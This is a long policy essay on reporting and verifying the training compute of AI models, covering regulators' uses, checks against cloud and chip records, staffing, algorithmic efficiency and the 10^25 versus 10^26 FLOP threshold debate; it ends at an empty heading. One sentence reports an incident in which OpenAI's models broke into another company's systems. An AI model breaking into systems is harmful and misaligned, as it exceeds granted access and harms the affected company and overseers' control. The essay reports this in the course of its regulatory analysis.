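A narrow count is easier to calculate consistently, but it can miss most of the computation that made a model capable. The invented model's own pretraining and post-training account for less than a third of the compute used to train it and its teacher. Leaving out the teacher's compute is more serious than leaving out experiments, because the student learns directly from the teacher's outputs, while experiments contribute mainly through what researchers learn from them.

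Developers could avoid choosing a single definition by reporting a narrow total for each model, with separate lines for synthetic data and any teacher model, and one annual company-wide figure for experiments. Nobody would then have to divide the experiments between models, and readers could still calculate a broader total for a model. Competitors would learn more from itemised figures than from a single total, though, because the items would show how heavily a developer relies on synthetic data or distillation. Developers would probably accept itemised reporting more readily if it were confidential.

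## What can a regulator do with a compute report, and can it check one?

A regulator can use a compute report to learn early that a company is training a large model, choose which models to test, and prepare its staff. A confidential report is enough for these purposes, but independent research and better public estimates need a published figure. Regulators can check a report against chip-hours, cloud providers' bills and electricity use. These checks should expose large errors, but when a model is close to a threshold they often won't show which side it falls on. Few regulators have both the legal power to demand such records and enough staff to study them.

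### The case for compulsory reporting

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available measure for deciding which models need a regulator's attention. It is easy to calculate, and developers know it early because they plan large training runs carefully before committing chips and money. Cloud providers can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data. Some other measures track risk more closely, but a regulator can't test a model's capabilities before the developer has trained it, or count its users before release.

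Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, points out that governments used to learn about a powerful new model from the company's own announcement. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess risks before and during training, and to give trusted bodies such as their home governments the details they couldn't publish. Belfield suggests what they could share before a large run begins:

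- the expected start and end dates
- the expected training compute in FLOP
- a description of the training data, including whether it contains biological sequences
- the model's expected capabilities, and whether they will approach a risk threshold
- how the company will watch for surprises during training
- the location, owner, computing power and main energy source of each cluster
- security measures
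- who will test the model, with what support, and for how long

Companies already hold all of this information, so he expects the paperwork to cost little compared with the run itself.

The dates of a training run matter as much as its total compute. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP can take a month or half a year, depending on the number of chips, so a regulator that knew only the total couldn't tell how long it had to prepare.

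The Seoul promises were voluntary, and most large developers have not disclosed their training compute. A legal duty covers the companies that would otherwise not report. If the law requires publication, the more open companies are no longer at a disadvantage from being the only ones to disclose.

#### Choosing which models to test

Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter, because it is a crude guide to risk. They compare it with screening rules in other fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the site more closely only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires extra risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

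Crossing the compute threshold for AI would lead to notification, testing and a risk assessment, and the results would determine which safeguards the developer needs. A regulator could require some precautions in the meantime and lift them if the tests showed they were unnecessary. Heim and Koessler would apply most AI rules regardless of compute, because a small model can also infringe copyright or discriminate against job applicants.

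A regulator that uses compute as a filter only has to know whether a model is above the threshold, but the actual figure also helps it set priorities. If five developers notify it of new models and it has enough staff to test two, it might reasonably start with a model trained with 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and leave one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ until later.

#### Preparing staff and security

Testing bodies can reserve staff and computers if they know when training will end, which Belfield thinks could even speed up evaluations. National cybersecurity agencies can help protect the cluster against spying and sabotage during the run. Heim and Koessler suggest that developers also use their own forecasts, tying security measures to expected compute so that strong protection is in place before anyone could steal the parameters.

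#### Energy use and public estimates

Training compute is an incomplete measure of energy use because chips differ in energy efficiency. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s would use about 49 gigawatt-hours, excluding cooling, at 40% utilisation and full power. On chips twice as efficient, the same run would use half as much. Regulators that care about energy should therefore ask developers for energy use directly, as the EU's documentation form does, and use the compute figure to check the answer.

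Regulators could also use reports to correct public estimates, which Anthropic says have typically been too high for its models. They wouldn't always have to name a model to do so. For example, a regulator with exact figures for twenty models could publish the average error in outsiders' estimates, if its confidentiality rules allowed that.

### Which uses need a public figure?

| Use | What the regulator needs | Is publication necessary? |
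|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Planned compute and dates | No |
| Choosing models to test | Compute before release | No |
| Staffing and security | Dates and cluster details | No, and some cluster details could help attackers |
| Tracking energy use | Energy use and type of chip | Only as totals for a company or the industry |
| Correcting public estimates | Compute for many models | Yes, at least as an average error |
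| Independent research | Compute and how the developer counted it | Yes |

Researchers have the clearest need for compute reports to be public. With figures for named models, they could measure how much of AI progress comes from larger training runs and how much from better methods. If the reports are confidential, only the government office that receives them can do this work, and it may not have time.

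Publication would also make the regulator more accountable, because outsiders could check whether it had overlooked a model above a threshold. Belfield adds that schools, universities and job centres could prepare for a more capable model if they knew one was coming, although a launch date and a plain description of its abilities would help them more than a number in FLOP.

Companies may object that competitors could use the expected compute and dates to infer a model's performance, cost and release date, and then change their own plans to get ahead. The worry about dates is stronger, because a rival learns fairly little from total compute alone. Belfield takes these objections seriously and would weigh commercial harm against public benefit for each item. He also thinks that publishing information or giving it to a government shouldn't break competition law, but that private exchanges between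 rivals might.

Shen and colleagues, who study rules on training data, describe three ways in which compulsory transparency falls short: the law requires information that doesn't serve its stated aim, nobody checks what is disclosed, or the disclosures change nothing. All three could apply to compute. For example, a law meant to inform the public about energy use would miss its aim if it required only a FLOP total. Shen and colleagues also cite research showing that most people can't make much use of the information that disclosure laws give them, but this matters less for compute figures, whose main readers would be specialists.

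#### Rounded figures

Publishing a rounded figure would reveal less. To meet the transparency indicators reproduced in *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, a developer must give the compute of the final run to one significant figure and say how it was measured. Rounding changes a number by at most a factor of 1.5, for example when 1.49 × 10²⁶ becomes 10²⁶. Epoch AI's best estimates have a margin of error of a factor of three in either direction, so even a rounded figure would be a clear improvement for researchers. It wouldn't always show whether a model had crossed a threshold, because 9.6 × 10²⁵ also rounds to 10²⁶, so the regulator would need the more precise number.

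A law could also delay publication until the model has been on sale for a year. By then competitors would gain less from the figure, but researchers could still use it. A prompt confidential report is more useful for oversight than a public one. Rounding the public figure and delaying its release would address much of the companies' objection to publishing it.

### What can a regulator compare the figure with?

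Large training runs are hard to hide completely. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* notes that they often need thousands of specialised chips, concentrated in data centres that use a lot of power. Other companies hold some of the resulting records. The United Nations scientific brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that inspectors can verify, now or soon, the amount of compute and how it is divided between training and other uses.

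| Record | Who usually holds it | What it can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hour logs | Developer | Chip time used by each run | How fast the chips worked |
| Usage and billing records | Cloud provider | Chip time sold to each customer | Which model the customer trained |
| Chip purchases | Sellers and export authorities | The most computing power a company could have | What the company did with it |
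| Electricity use | Data centre or power company | Rough level of activity at a site | How the site divided its chips between jobs |

#### Checking the developer's own numbers

The easiest check is to calculate training compute from the model's design and again from the hardware, then compare the results. The EU's AI Office can request all the main inputs. But developers report total parameters on its form, so for a mixture-of-experts model the office would also need the number active per token.

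Suppose a developer reports 9.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with 300 billion active parameters, trained on 50 trillion tokens over 2.6 million chip-days on H100s. Six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens gives the same total. At their peak 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the reported total implies utilisation of about 40%, which is normal. If the developer had reported 5.2 million chip-days, utilisation would have been 20%, and the regulator would have reason to ask about lost time, failed runs or training missing from the total. The regulator can also check reported energy use. At 700 watts per chip, 2.6 million chip-days come to about 44 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone, so the developer would need to explain a reported figure of 15 gigawatt-hours.

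Belfield recommends a similar comparison before training starts, between the planned duration, compute, amount of data and expected capabilities. If these are consistent with each other, a government can have more confidence in each of them, and if they aren't, it knows what to ask about.

#### Cloud providers' records

All the numbers in that example come from the developer, so a regulator would also want records from another source. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), cloud providers already record the type of chip, chip-hours, power draw and network traffic for commercial reasons. They can often tell what kind of work a customer is doing without reading the customer's files. Classifiers, programs that sort data into categories, identified AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. That is accurate enough to help a regulator decide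 where to look, but not to prove what a company did.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how an audit of these records could work. The provider gathers each customer's usage logs and bills, calculates a total in FLOP from the hardware, and checks the underlying chip-hours against those it billed. Twice a year, it sends the totals to the US Bureau of Industry and Security or an approved auditor. If the provider can't measure utilisation, it assumes a standard value or infers one from power use.

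They designed these audits for possible limits on how much computing foreign cloud companies may sell, and rate their likely effectiveness as medium. The same records could help a regulator check a compute report. But a provider's total for a customer covers all the work that customer runs there, so an auditor would still have to separate a training run from experiments and from serving users. The regulator would also need to combine records from several companies, since large developers buy from more than one. When a developer trains in its own data centres, as Google does, there is no separate cloud provider to ask.

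#### Chip purchases and electricity

Purchase records give an upper limit on a company's computing power. Export licences and shipping records list the quantities of advanced chips that American companies send abroad, but Avellar and Grunewald note that these are running totals of shipments and don't show what is at a site today. Some foreign data centres with special approval must already keep inventories and report on them every six months.

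Financial filings can also help a regulator check a compute report. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revised share-sale documents put its short-term compute purchases at $5.0 billion for one quarter. A regulator could compare such a sum with the company-wide computing time in a report, but couldn't use it to check the figure for a single model, because one training run may account for a small part of the spending.

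Electricity use is harder to interpret but useful for finding undeclared sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) distinguishes between accounting for every chip that could train a model and confirming that the declared chips did what their owner claimed. The paper uses national grid records only for the first task, and does not cover data centres that generate their own power. A domestic regulator checking one company's report mostly faces the second task, and metered electricity use is only a rough guide to what the chips did.

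#### Accounting for all the chips

Regulators sometimes need to know that a company did not carry out a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends "compute accounting", in which inspectors add up the verified uses of a data centre's compute and check whether the remaining capacity would be enough for a prohibited run. Inspectors can test the declared uses by repeating parts of the work.

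A data centre with 50,000 H100s has 108 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If inspectors confirm that 100 million of these were used to serve customers and run small experiments, 8 million remain. Even at peak 16-bit speed, those could supply only about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so they couldn't have trained a 10²⁶ FLOP model at any level of utilisation.

Inspectors also have trouble comparing the declared FLOP with what the chips did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work. EU guidelines let developers leave out repeated calculations, so a developer might correctly declare 10²⁵ FLOP for a run in which its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A regulator unaware of the omission could mistake the 50% gap for a false report.

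Future chips could make the accounting less intrusive. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes receipts that would confirm how much computing each job used without revealing the job's contents. A developer could then show that its jobs added up to the full capacity of its data centres and that no job was part of a run above a threshold.

None of these checks is certain to expose a company determined to misreport its training compute. Records from outside the company can show that a total is wrong by a factor of five. They are much less likely to show whether a model took 9 × 10²⁵ or 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because utilisation normally varies by more than that. An auditor would need the developer's detailed logs to settle such a case.

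### Dean and Larsen's proposal to log all computing work

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a four-step plan for AI companies to log everything their chips do and publish an audited summary.

1. The company records every job in chip-hours, with the user, type of chip and time. For research, it also stores the code and datasets, along with links to any other jobs that the work started. For use of a finished model, it notes which model ran and how many tokens it processed. Entries for customer use also show whether the output later went into training.
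2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and estimates how much capacity sat idle. People and AI systems then sort the work by whether it makes AI more capable. Research that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work.
3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks. It explains its methods, likely errors and unresolved discrepancies, and describes a random sample of around 30 projects that it classed as having no effect on capabilities.
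4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented company:

| Activity | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with output later used in training | 2% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |

They want these figures as a basis for slowing AI development. In a second example, the company limits capabilities work to 20% of its compute and uses 51% to serve customers. Readers could follow such a change without learning how many chips the company has, but without that total, the shares wouldn't reveal any model's training compute.

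The underlying log would be more useful for that purpose. An auditor could add up the chip-hours of the jobs that led to a particular model, with separate totals for pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data. The regulator could then apply its own counting rule instead of relying on the developer's. It would still need utilisation figures to convert chip-hours into FLOP.

The hardest part is deciding which work improves capabilities. Dean and Larsen admit that the definition is difficult and has many borderline cases. They argue that a precise boundary matters less than ensuring that no work on the safe side of it greatly improves capabilities. The sampled project descriptions would help outsiders judge whether a company had classified its work reasonably.

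Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move it to financial reports or a law with stronger penalties. Executives who face liability for a false statement have a reason to check the figures themselves. Dean and Larsen also estimate that a more demanding audit could keep the error to about 6%.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any agreement to slow AI development depends on knowing what all of a company's chips are doing, even one that only requires approval before a training run. Auditors would have to confirm the declared shares of compute and make sure that no computing took place out of their sight. Lifland considers independent verification essential and publication desirable but less necessary, and he describes his confidence in the argument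 as medium.

Anthropic's 2026 figures for safety work and research by AI show that a company can calculate shares of this kind for one week. Recording every job and letting auditors inspect the log would be a much larger commitment.

### Do regulators have enough people?

The EU has the strongest legal powers over compute reports but a small team to use them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives a similar count for the safety unit. It reports that technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in that unit, mostly with technical backgrounds.

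If Kumar and Manning's forecast of 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 is right, a unit of 36 people would have roughly three to nine models per person. They must also deal with safety incidents.

The Office is growing. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance have 71 people between them, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts during 2027. That would bring the two units to about 111 people, but Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had called for at least 200, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In September 2026, eight think tanks asked the Commission to expand the team of 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). AI Founders expects the current team to respond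 mainly to complaints instead of checking companies systematically.

Insiders may make up for some of the shortage. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build on someone else's model. An employee who knows that a compute figure is wrong could save investigators months of work. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites *New York Times* reporting that limits on staff and money have already hampered enforcement.

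Britain has the opposite problem. Its AI Security Institute started with £100 million, more than double the EU AI Office's €46.5 million, and has recruited strong technical staff. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. But the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it depends on their goodwill.

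In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have received the compute reports required by the 2023 executive order. Avellar and Grunewald describe the bureau as short of money and reliant on outdated technology, even for its existing work on exports. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for it in fiscal year 2027, which they think would still leave a gap. They recommend having approved private auditors do much of the checking, but the government has no system for approving them yet.

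Singer, Ziosi and colleagues support California's "trust but verify" approach because it produces evidence before lawmakers commit to stricter rules. But they conclude that the state needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Officials still have to decide which companies the law should cover, how much detail to expect in safety frameworks, and which incident reports to deal with first. Compute reports could help them decide which companies to cover, but SB 53 doesn't require any.

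Even a small regulator could compare the main numbers in every compute report, since the calculations are simple. It could then reserve full audits for models close to a threshold and for reports whose numbers don't match, and bring in outside auditors for work its own staff couldn't cover.

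## Where does compute reporting fail as a tool of oversight?

Even an accurate compute figure can mislead a regulator about a model's capability. Developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability, and some kinds of training raise capability much more than others for the same number of operations. A fixed threshold therefore misses a growing number of capable models over time. If the largest training runs keep growing, it will also cover more ordinary models.

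### Better algorithms

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take less than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about 15 months.

On 1,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation, the training time would fall from eight years to less than three months over those two years. This matters for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, a proposal that would let developers publish their algorithmic advances on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to use them.

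To get the sixfold figure, Ho and colleagues first combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. They then assumed that the score depends on training compute and on the quality of the developer's methods:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is the capability score, F is training compute in FLOP, k measures the gain from using more compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta used the same methods but different amounts of compute within each family, so the differences in capability show the effect of compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which means the compute needed to reach the same C fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

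| Family used to find k | k | Annual fall in compute | 10²⁶ FLOP becomes, after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ |

The sixfold annual fall is a central estimate from twelve models by one company. Given the statistical uncertainty, the true figure could be anywhere from no fall to a 50-fold one. Ho and colleagues are also suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result, but kept it because they had no strong reason to exclude it. A regulator shouldn't build a schedule around the sixfold estimate.

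The arithmetic also assumes a constant rate, both at every scale of training and over time. Many new methods help large runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design saves only 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. Progress near the legal thresholds could therefore be faster than the average across all scales.

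The rate of efficiency gains has probably changed over time too. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026, according to Cotra and colleagues. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). None of these measures efficiency directly, since extra compute may explain part of each. But if efficiency gains also came twice as fast, 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be reached in one year instead of two.

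Secrecy makes the rate harder to measure, because estimating b for a leading model requires its training compute, which outsiders can only estimate for most proprietary models. If they have overestimated the compute of recent models, as Anthropic says they have for Claude, they have also underestimated how fast methods are improving.

CNAS, an American think tank, once projected that cheaper hardware and better algorithms would together cut the cost of training a model to any given level of capability about a thousandfold in five years, or fourfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that costs $140 million to train today would cost about $140,000 in five years.

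Developers also differ at any given time in how much capability they get from the same amount of compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than three times its speculative estimate for Opus 4. A regulator who tested models starting with those that used the most compute would have tested Grok 4 first and might have learned little from it.

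### Unequal returns to compute

A total in FLOP gives every operation the same weight. In *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind argue that this is a mistake for reasoning training, the kind of post-training that teaches a model to work through problems at length. They compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, its reasoning model o1 set to think for longest:

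| Test | GPT-4o | o1-high |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 48% | 77% |
| MATH Level 5 (the hardest level of a mathematics test) | 50% | 95% |

They estimate that the reasoning training took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. They expect the scores would barely have changed if OpenAI had used the same compute for more pretraining.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding 10% for the extra training behind one of the largest jumps in AI capability would bring the total to about 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission allows a 30% margin of error in reported figures, so a lawful report could fail to show that extra training.

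This comparison is weaker than it looks. OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o or said how much compute the reasoning training took, so both the base model and the compute figure are best guesses. Some of the improvement also came from letting o1 think for longer when it answered. Reinforcement learning works especially well on mathematics and science questions because a computer can check the answers, so the scores probably overstate the gain across all kinds of work.

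DeepSeek provides a better documented case. Its R1-Zero model scored 10% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 training steps. The reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3, which took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That would raise the total to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. National authorities in the EU receive only the order of magnitude, so they would get the same figure for the model before and after reinforcement learning.

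Lawmakers could account for better pretraining methods by lowering the threshold every year or two, but that would probably not be enough when the mix of training methods is changing as well. A rule could instead give extra weight to reasoning training, for instance by counting each operation ten times. But the gain from reasoning training depends on how strong the pretrained model is and how much reasoning training it has already had, so no single weight would stay right for long.

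Part of the mismatch may correct itself. When the article appeared, developers were increasing their reasoning-training compute about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- or fivefold a year. At that rate, reasoning training would soon account for much of the total, and a regulator would at least notice its size. The total still wouldn't show whether a developer had put 10²⁵ FLOP into pretraining or reinforcement learning, which is one more reason to ask developers to report the two separately.

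### Capability added after training

A developer or customer can also make a finished model more capable without training it further. Anthropic's Claude Code gives the Claude models access to a programmer's files and tools, which makes them much better at writing software. OpenAI's o3 scores considerably higher when it can use tools, with no change in its training compute.

Longer thinking has a similar effect. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it first reasons for 100,000 tokens, it uses about 2 × 10¹⁶, a hundred times as much. None of this counts as training compute, and the user often chooses how long the model thinks.

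A compute report describes a model on the day training ended. A year later, the developer might connect the model to a code editor, a web browser or a team of other AI agents. The report would still be accurate, but it wouldn't reflect the change. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind expect the gap between a bare model and the same model inside a well-designed product to widen.

### How many models will cross the thresholds?

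While better methods let capable models stay below a threshold, larger budgets push more models over it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts how many notable models, meaning those that are influential, widely used or state of the art, will have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP:

| By the start of | Conservative scenario | Median scenario | Aggressive scenario |
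|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

For its forecast, Epoch AI projects the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training duration. It then assumes that other models will follow the historical pattern, in which a few developers train near the maximum and many use far less. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, and more than 100 models pass 10²⁷ FLOP by 2030. Kumar and Manning expect 103 to 306 models to exceed the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 of those to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP as well.

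Nobody outside the companies can properly check the first row, even though the start of 2027 is only weeks away. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of the largest models, only Grok-3 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4 are above 10²⁶. Grok 4 adds a third. Outsiders have guessed that GPT-4.5, Mythos, Fable and Opus 5.5 may also be above it. Even with every guess included, the count is seven, which is well short of 30 and below the conservative forecast of 10.

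Slower growth in compute could explain the shortfall. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP is some evidence for this. But OpenAI, Google and several Chinese developers have released many models without publishing a figure, and some of those could be above that threshold. Epoch AI based the forecast only on models whose compute it could estimate. In 2023, it could do so for 44 of the 70 notable models that involved a new training run.

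There is the same ambiguity about the largest known run. If the largest runs had kept growing 4.6-fold a year from Grok-3's 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, they would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ by July 2026. Yet a summary on Epoch AI's website that links to polling data from July 2026 still lists Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶, as the largest known. Either the largest runs have nearly stopped growing, or developers no longer disclose enough about them for anyone to tell.

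If hundreds of models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, regulators need more staff or a higher threshold. But if developers can reach the frontier with less compute than that, as McCandlish says some of Anthropic's 2026 models did, regulators need a lower threshold or a different test. Epoch AI's forecast doesn't settle which response is needed, because its model omits algorithmic progress.

A threshold could also be set relative to the largest training run. Kumar and Manning find that such a threshold would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which a small office could handle. But the regulator would need to know the size of the largest run to apply it, so the rule depends on compute reporting even more than a fixed threshold does.

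A moving threshold also follows the size of the largest training run rather than any particular danger. Suppose the largest run today took 10²⁷ FLOP and the law covers models above a tenth of that, or 10²⁶. If the largest run grows fourfold in a year, the threshold rises to 4 × 10²⁶. Over the same year, at Ho and colleagues' central rate, the compute needed for a dangerous capability would fall from 10²⁶ FLOP to 1.7 × 10²⁵, about a twenty-fourth of the new threshold.

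### Should the threshold be 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP?

When Anthropic supported California's SB 53, it described a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers, because the higher threshold can miss capable models. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, outside the rules. That would be a serious failure for a threshold meant to identify the most dangerous models, but outsiders can't confirm the claim because OpenAI hasn't published the models' training compute.

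David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected on 30 November to the proposed lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that it would reach smaller firms and independent developers whose systems are much less capable than the leading ones. He said the rule would protect large companies from competition because they can absorb compliance costs more easily. He put the leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold.

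Sacks is right that a start-up could afford a 10²⁵ FLOP training run, which costs about $14 million on H100s at $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation. But his objection applies fully only if the threshold covers every developer, and Anthropic's proposal is for large ones. If lawmakers kept a revenue test like the one in SB 53, which defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, most start-ups would be exempt from the heavier duties.

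The two sides also disagree about a fact that the companies could settle:

| Source | Training compute of leading models | 10²⁵ FLOP as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks | about 10²⁷ FLOP | 1% |
| Epoch AI, largest known run (Grok 4) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2% |
| Anthropic, most of its 2026 models | less than 10²⁶ FLOP | more than 10% |

If Sacks's figure of 10²⁷ FLOP is typical of the frontier, a threshold of 10²⁵ would cover models trained with a hundredth of the frontier's compute, and his worry about overreach is reasonable. If Anthropic's models are typical, 10²⁵ would cover models fairly close to the frontier, while 10²⁶ would miss many frontier models. No public figure supports 10²⁷, but none rules it out for OpenAI or Google. Anthropic may also be unusually efficient, as McCandlish believes. Exact totals for a dozen leading models would resolve most of this uncertainty, leaving lawmakers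 to decide how far below the frontier the duties should reach.

The case for a lower threshold gets stronger over time. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, a developer could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP models with 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2028. By then, the smaller systems that Sacks wants to leave alone would be as capable as the ones California regulates now. Lawmakers could accept this if they care only about frontier models, but a capability that helps someone build a biological weapon is no less dangerous once better models exist.

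Sacks objects more broadly to government approval of AI models. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability, under which people harmed by a product can claim compensation from its maker. The EU's stricter liability rules apply from 9 December 2026. Liability needs no compute threshold, so it avoids the argument about numbers, but it gives regulators no warning because a claim begins only after someone has been harmed.

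In August, Sacks had accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, replied that licensing doesn't have to let established companies capture their regulator, and that many industries thrive under safety rules. That is a fair answer about licensing in general, but it doesn't show that fixed costs would be harmless in AI, where a developer with a $14 million training budget could spend a noticeable part of it on lawyers and testing.

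### The case for keeping a threshold

The researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind would use a threshold only to identify models that deserve a closer look, whereas many of these criticisms assume that it should measure danger. The researchers expect new capabilities to keep appearing first among the developers that spend the most on compute. Heim and Koessler want regulators to update thresholds and combine them with other measures as the technology changes.

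A compute threshold also spares small developers the work of assessing their models. A university group that trains a model with 10²³ FLOP can be sure that neither California's law nor the EU's rules on systemic risk apply to it, without hiring anyone to assess the model's capabilities. Most other tests would require every developer to do some assessment.

This defence works well against the complaint that thresholds catch too many models, because a regulator that looks at a harmless model loses some time and can then drop the case. It works less well against the complaint that thresholds miss capable models, because nobody takes a closer look at a model that the filter never flagged. Algorithmic progress and reasoning training both cause thresholds to miss capable models, so they weaken compute thresholds more than a growing number of models does.

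A regulator can reduce the damage by setting a low threshold and requiring little at first. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, a developer might only have to report its compute and a few test results, with heavier duties for models that do well on the tests. This would also answer part of Sacks's objection, since a short report costs a start-up far less than a full safety programme.

### What could regulators add?

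#### Capability tests

Testing a model directly avoids having to guess its capabilities from compute. A test also captures gains from better methods, reasoning training and any tools the testers provide. But a regulator can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so it would still need compute or some other early signal to know when to prepare.

Scores also vary with the prompt, the tools and the reasoning time a model is given. A company that wanted to stay below a capability threshold would therefore have an incentive to test its model under conditions that lower its score. Ho and colleagues add that many benchmarks contain errors or have little in common with real work. A benchmark also stops distinguishing between models once nearly all of them score close to 100%.

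Their combined score would stay useful longer than any single benchmark, but an average can hide a specialised strength. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a software engineering test than its overall score predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test that involves images. A regulator worried about hacking should therefore test a model's hacking ability directly.

A combined score might be more useful for tracking the whole industry. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. They also got false alarms in 38% of the simulations where nothing had changed, so a regulator should treat such a signal as a reason to ask companies questions rather than a trigger for legal duties.

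A compute total doesn't reflect improvements in pretraining methods, so a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considers pretraining loss, which Pachocki proposed as a basis for common limits, "directionally much better than just compute". But loss leaves out reinforcement learning. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Anthropic warns that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to add capability.

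#### Spending and revenue

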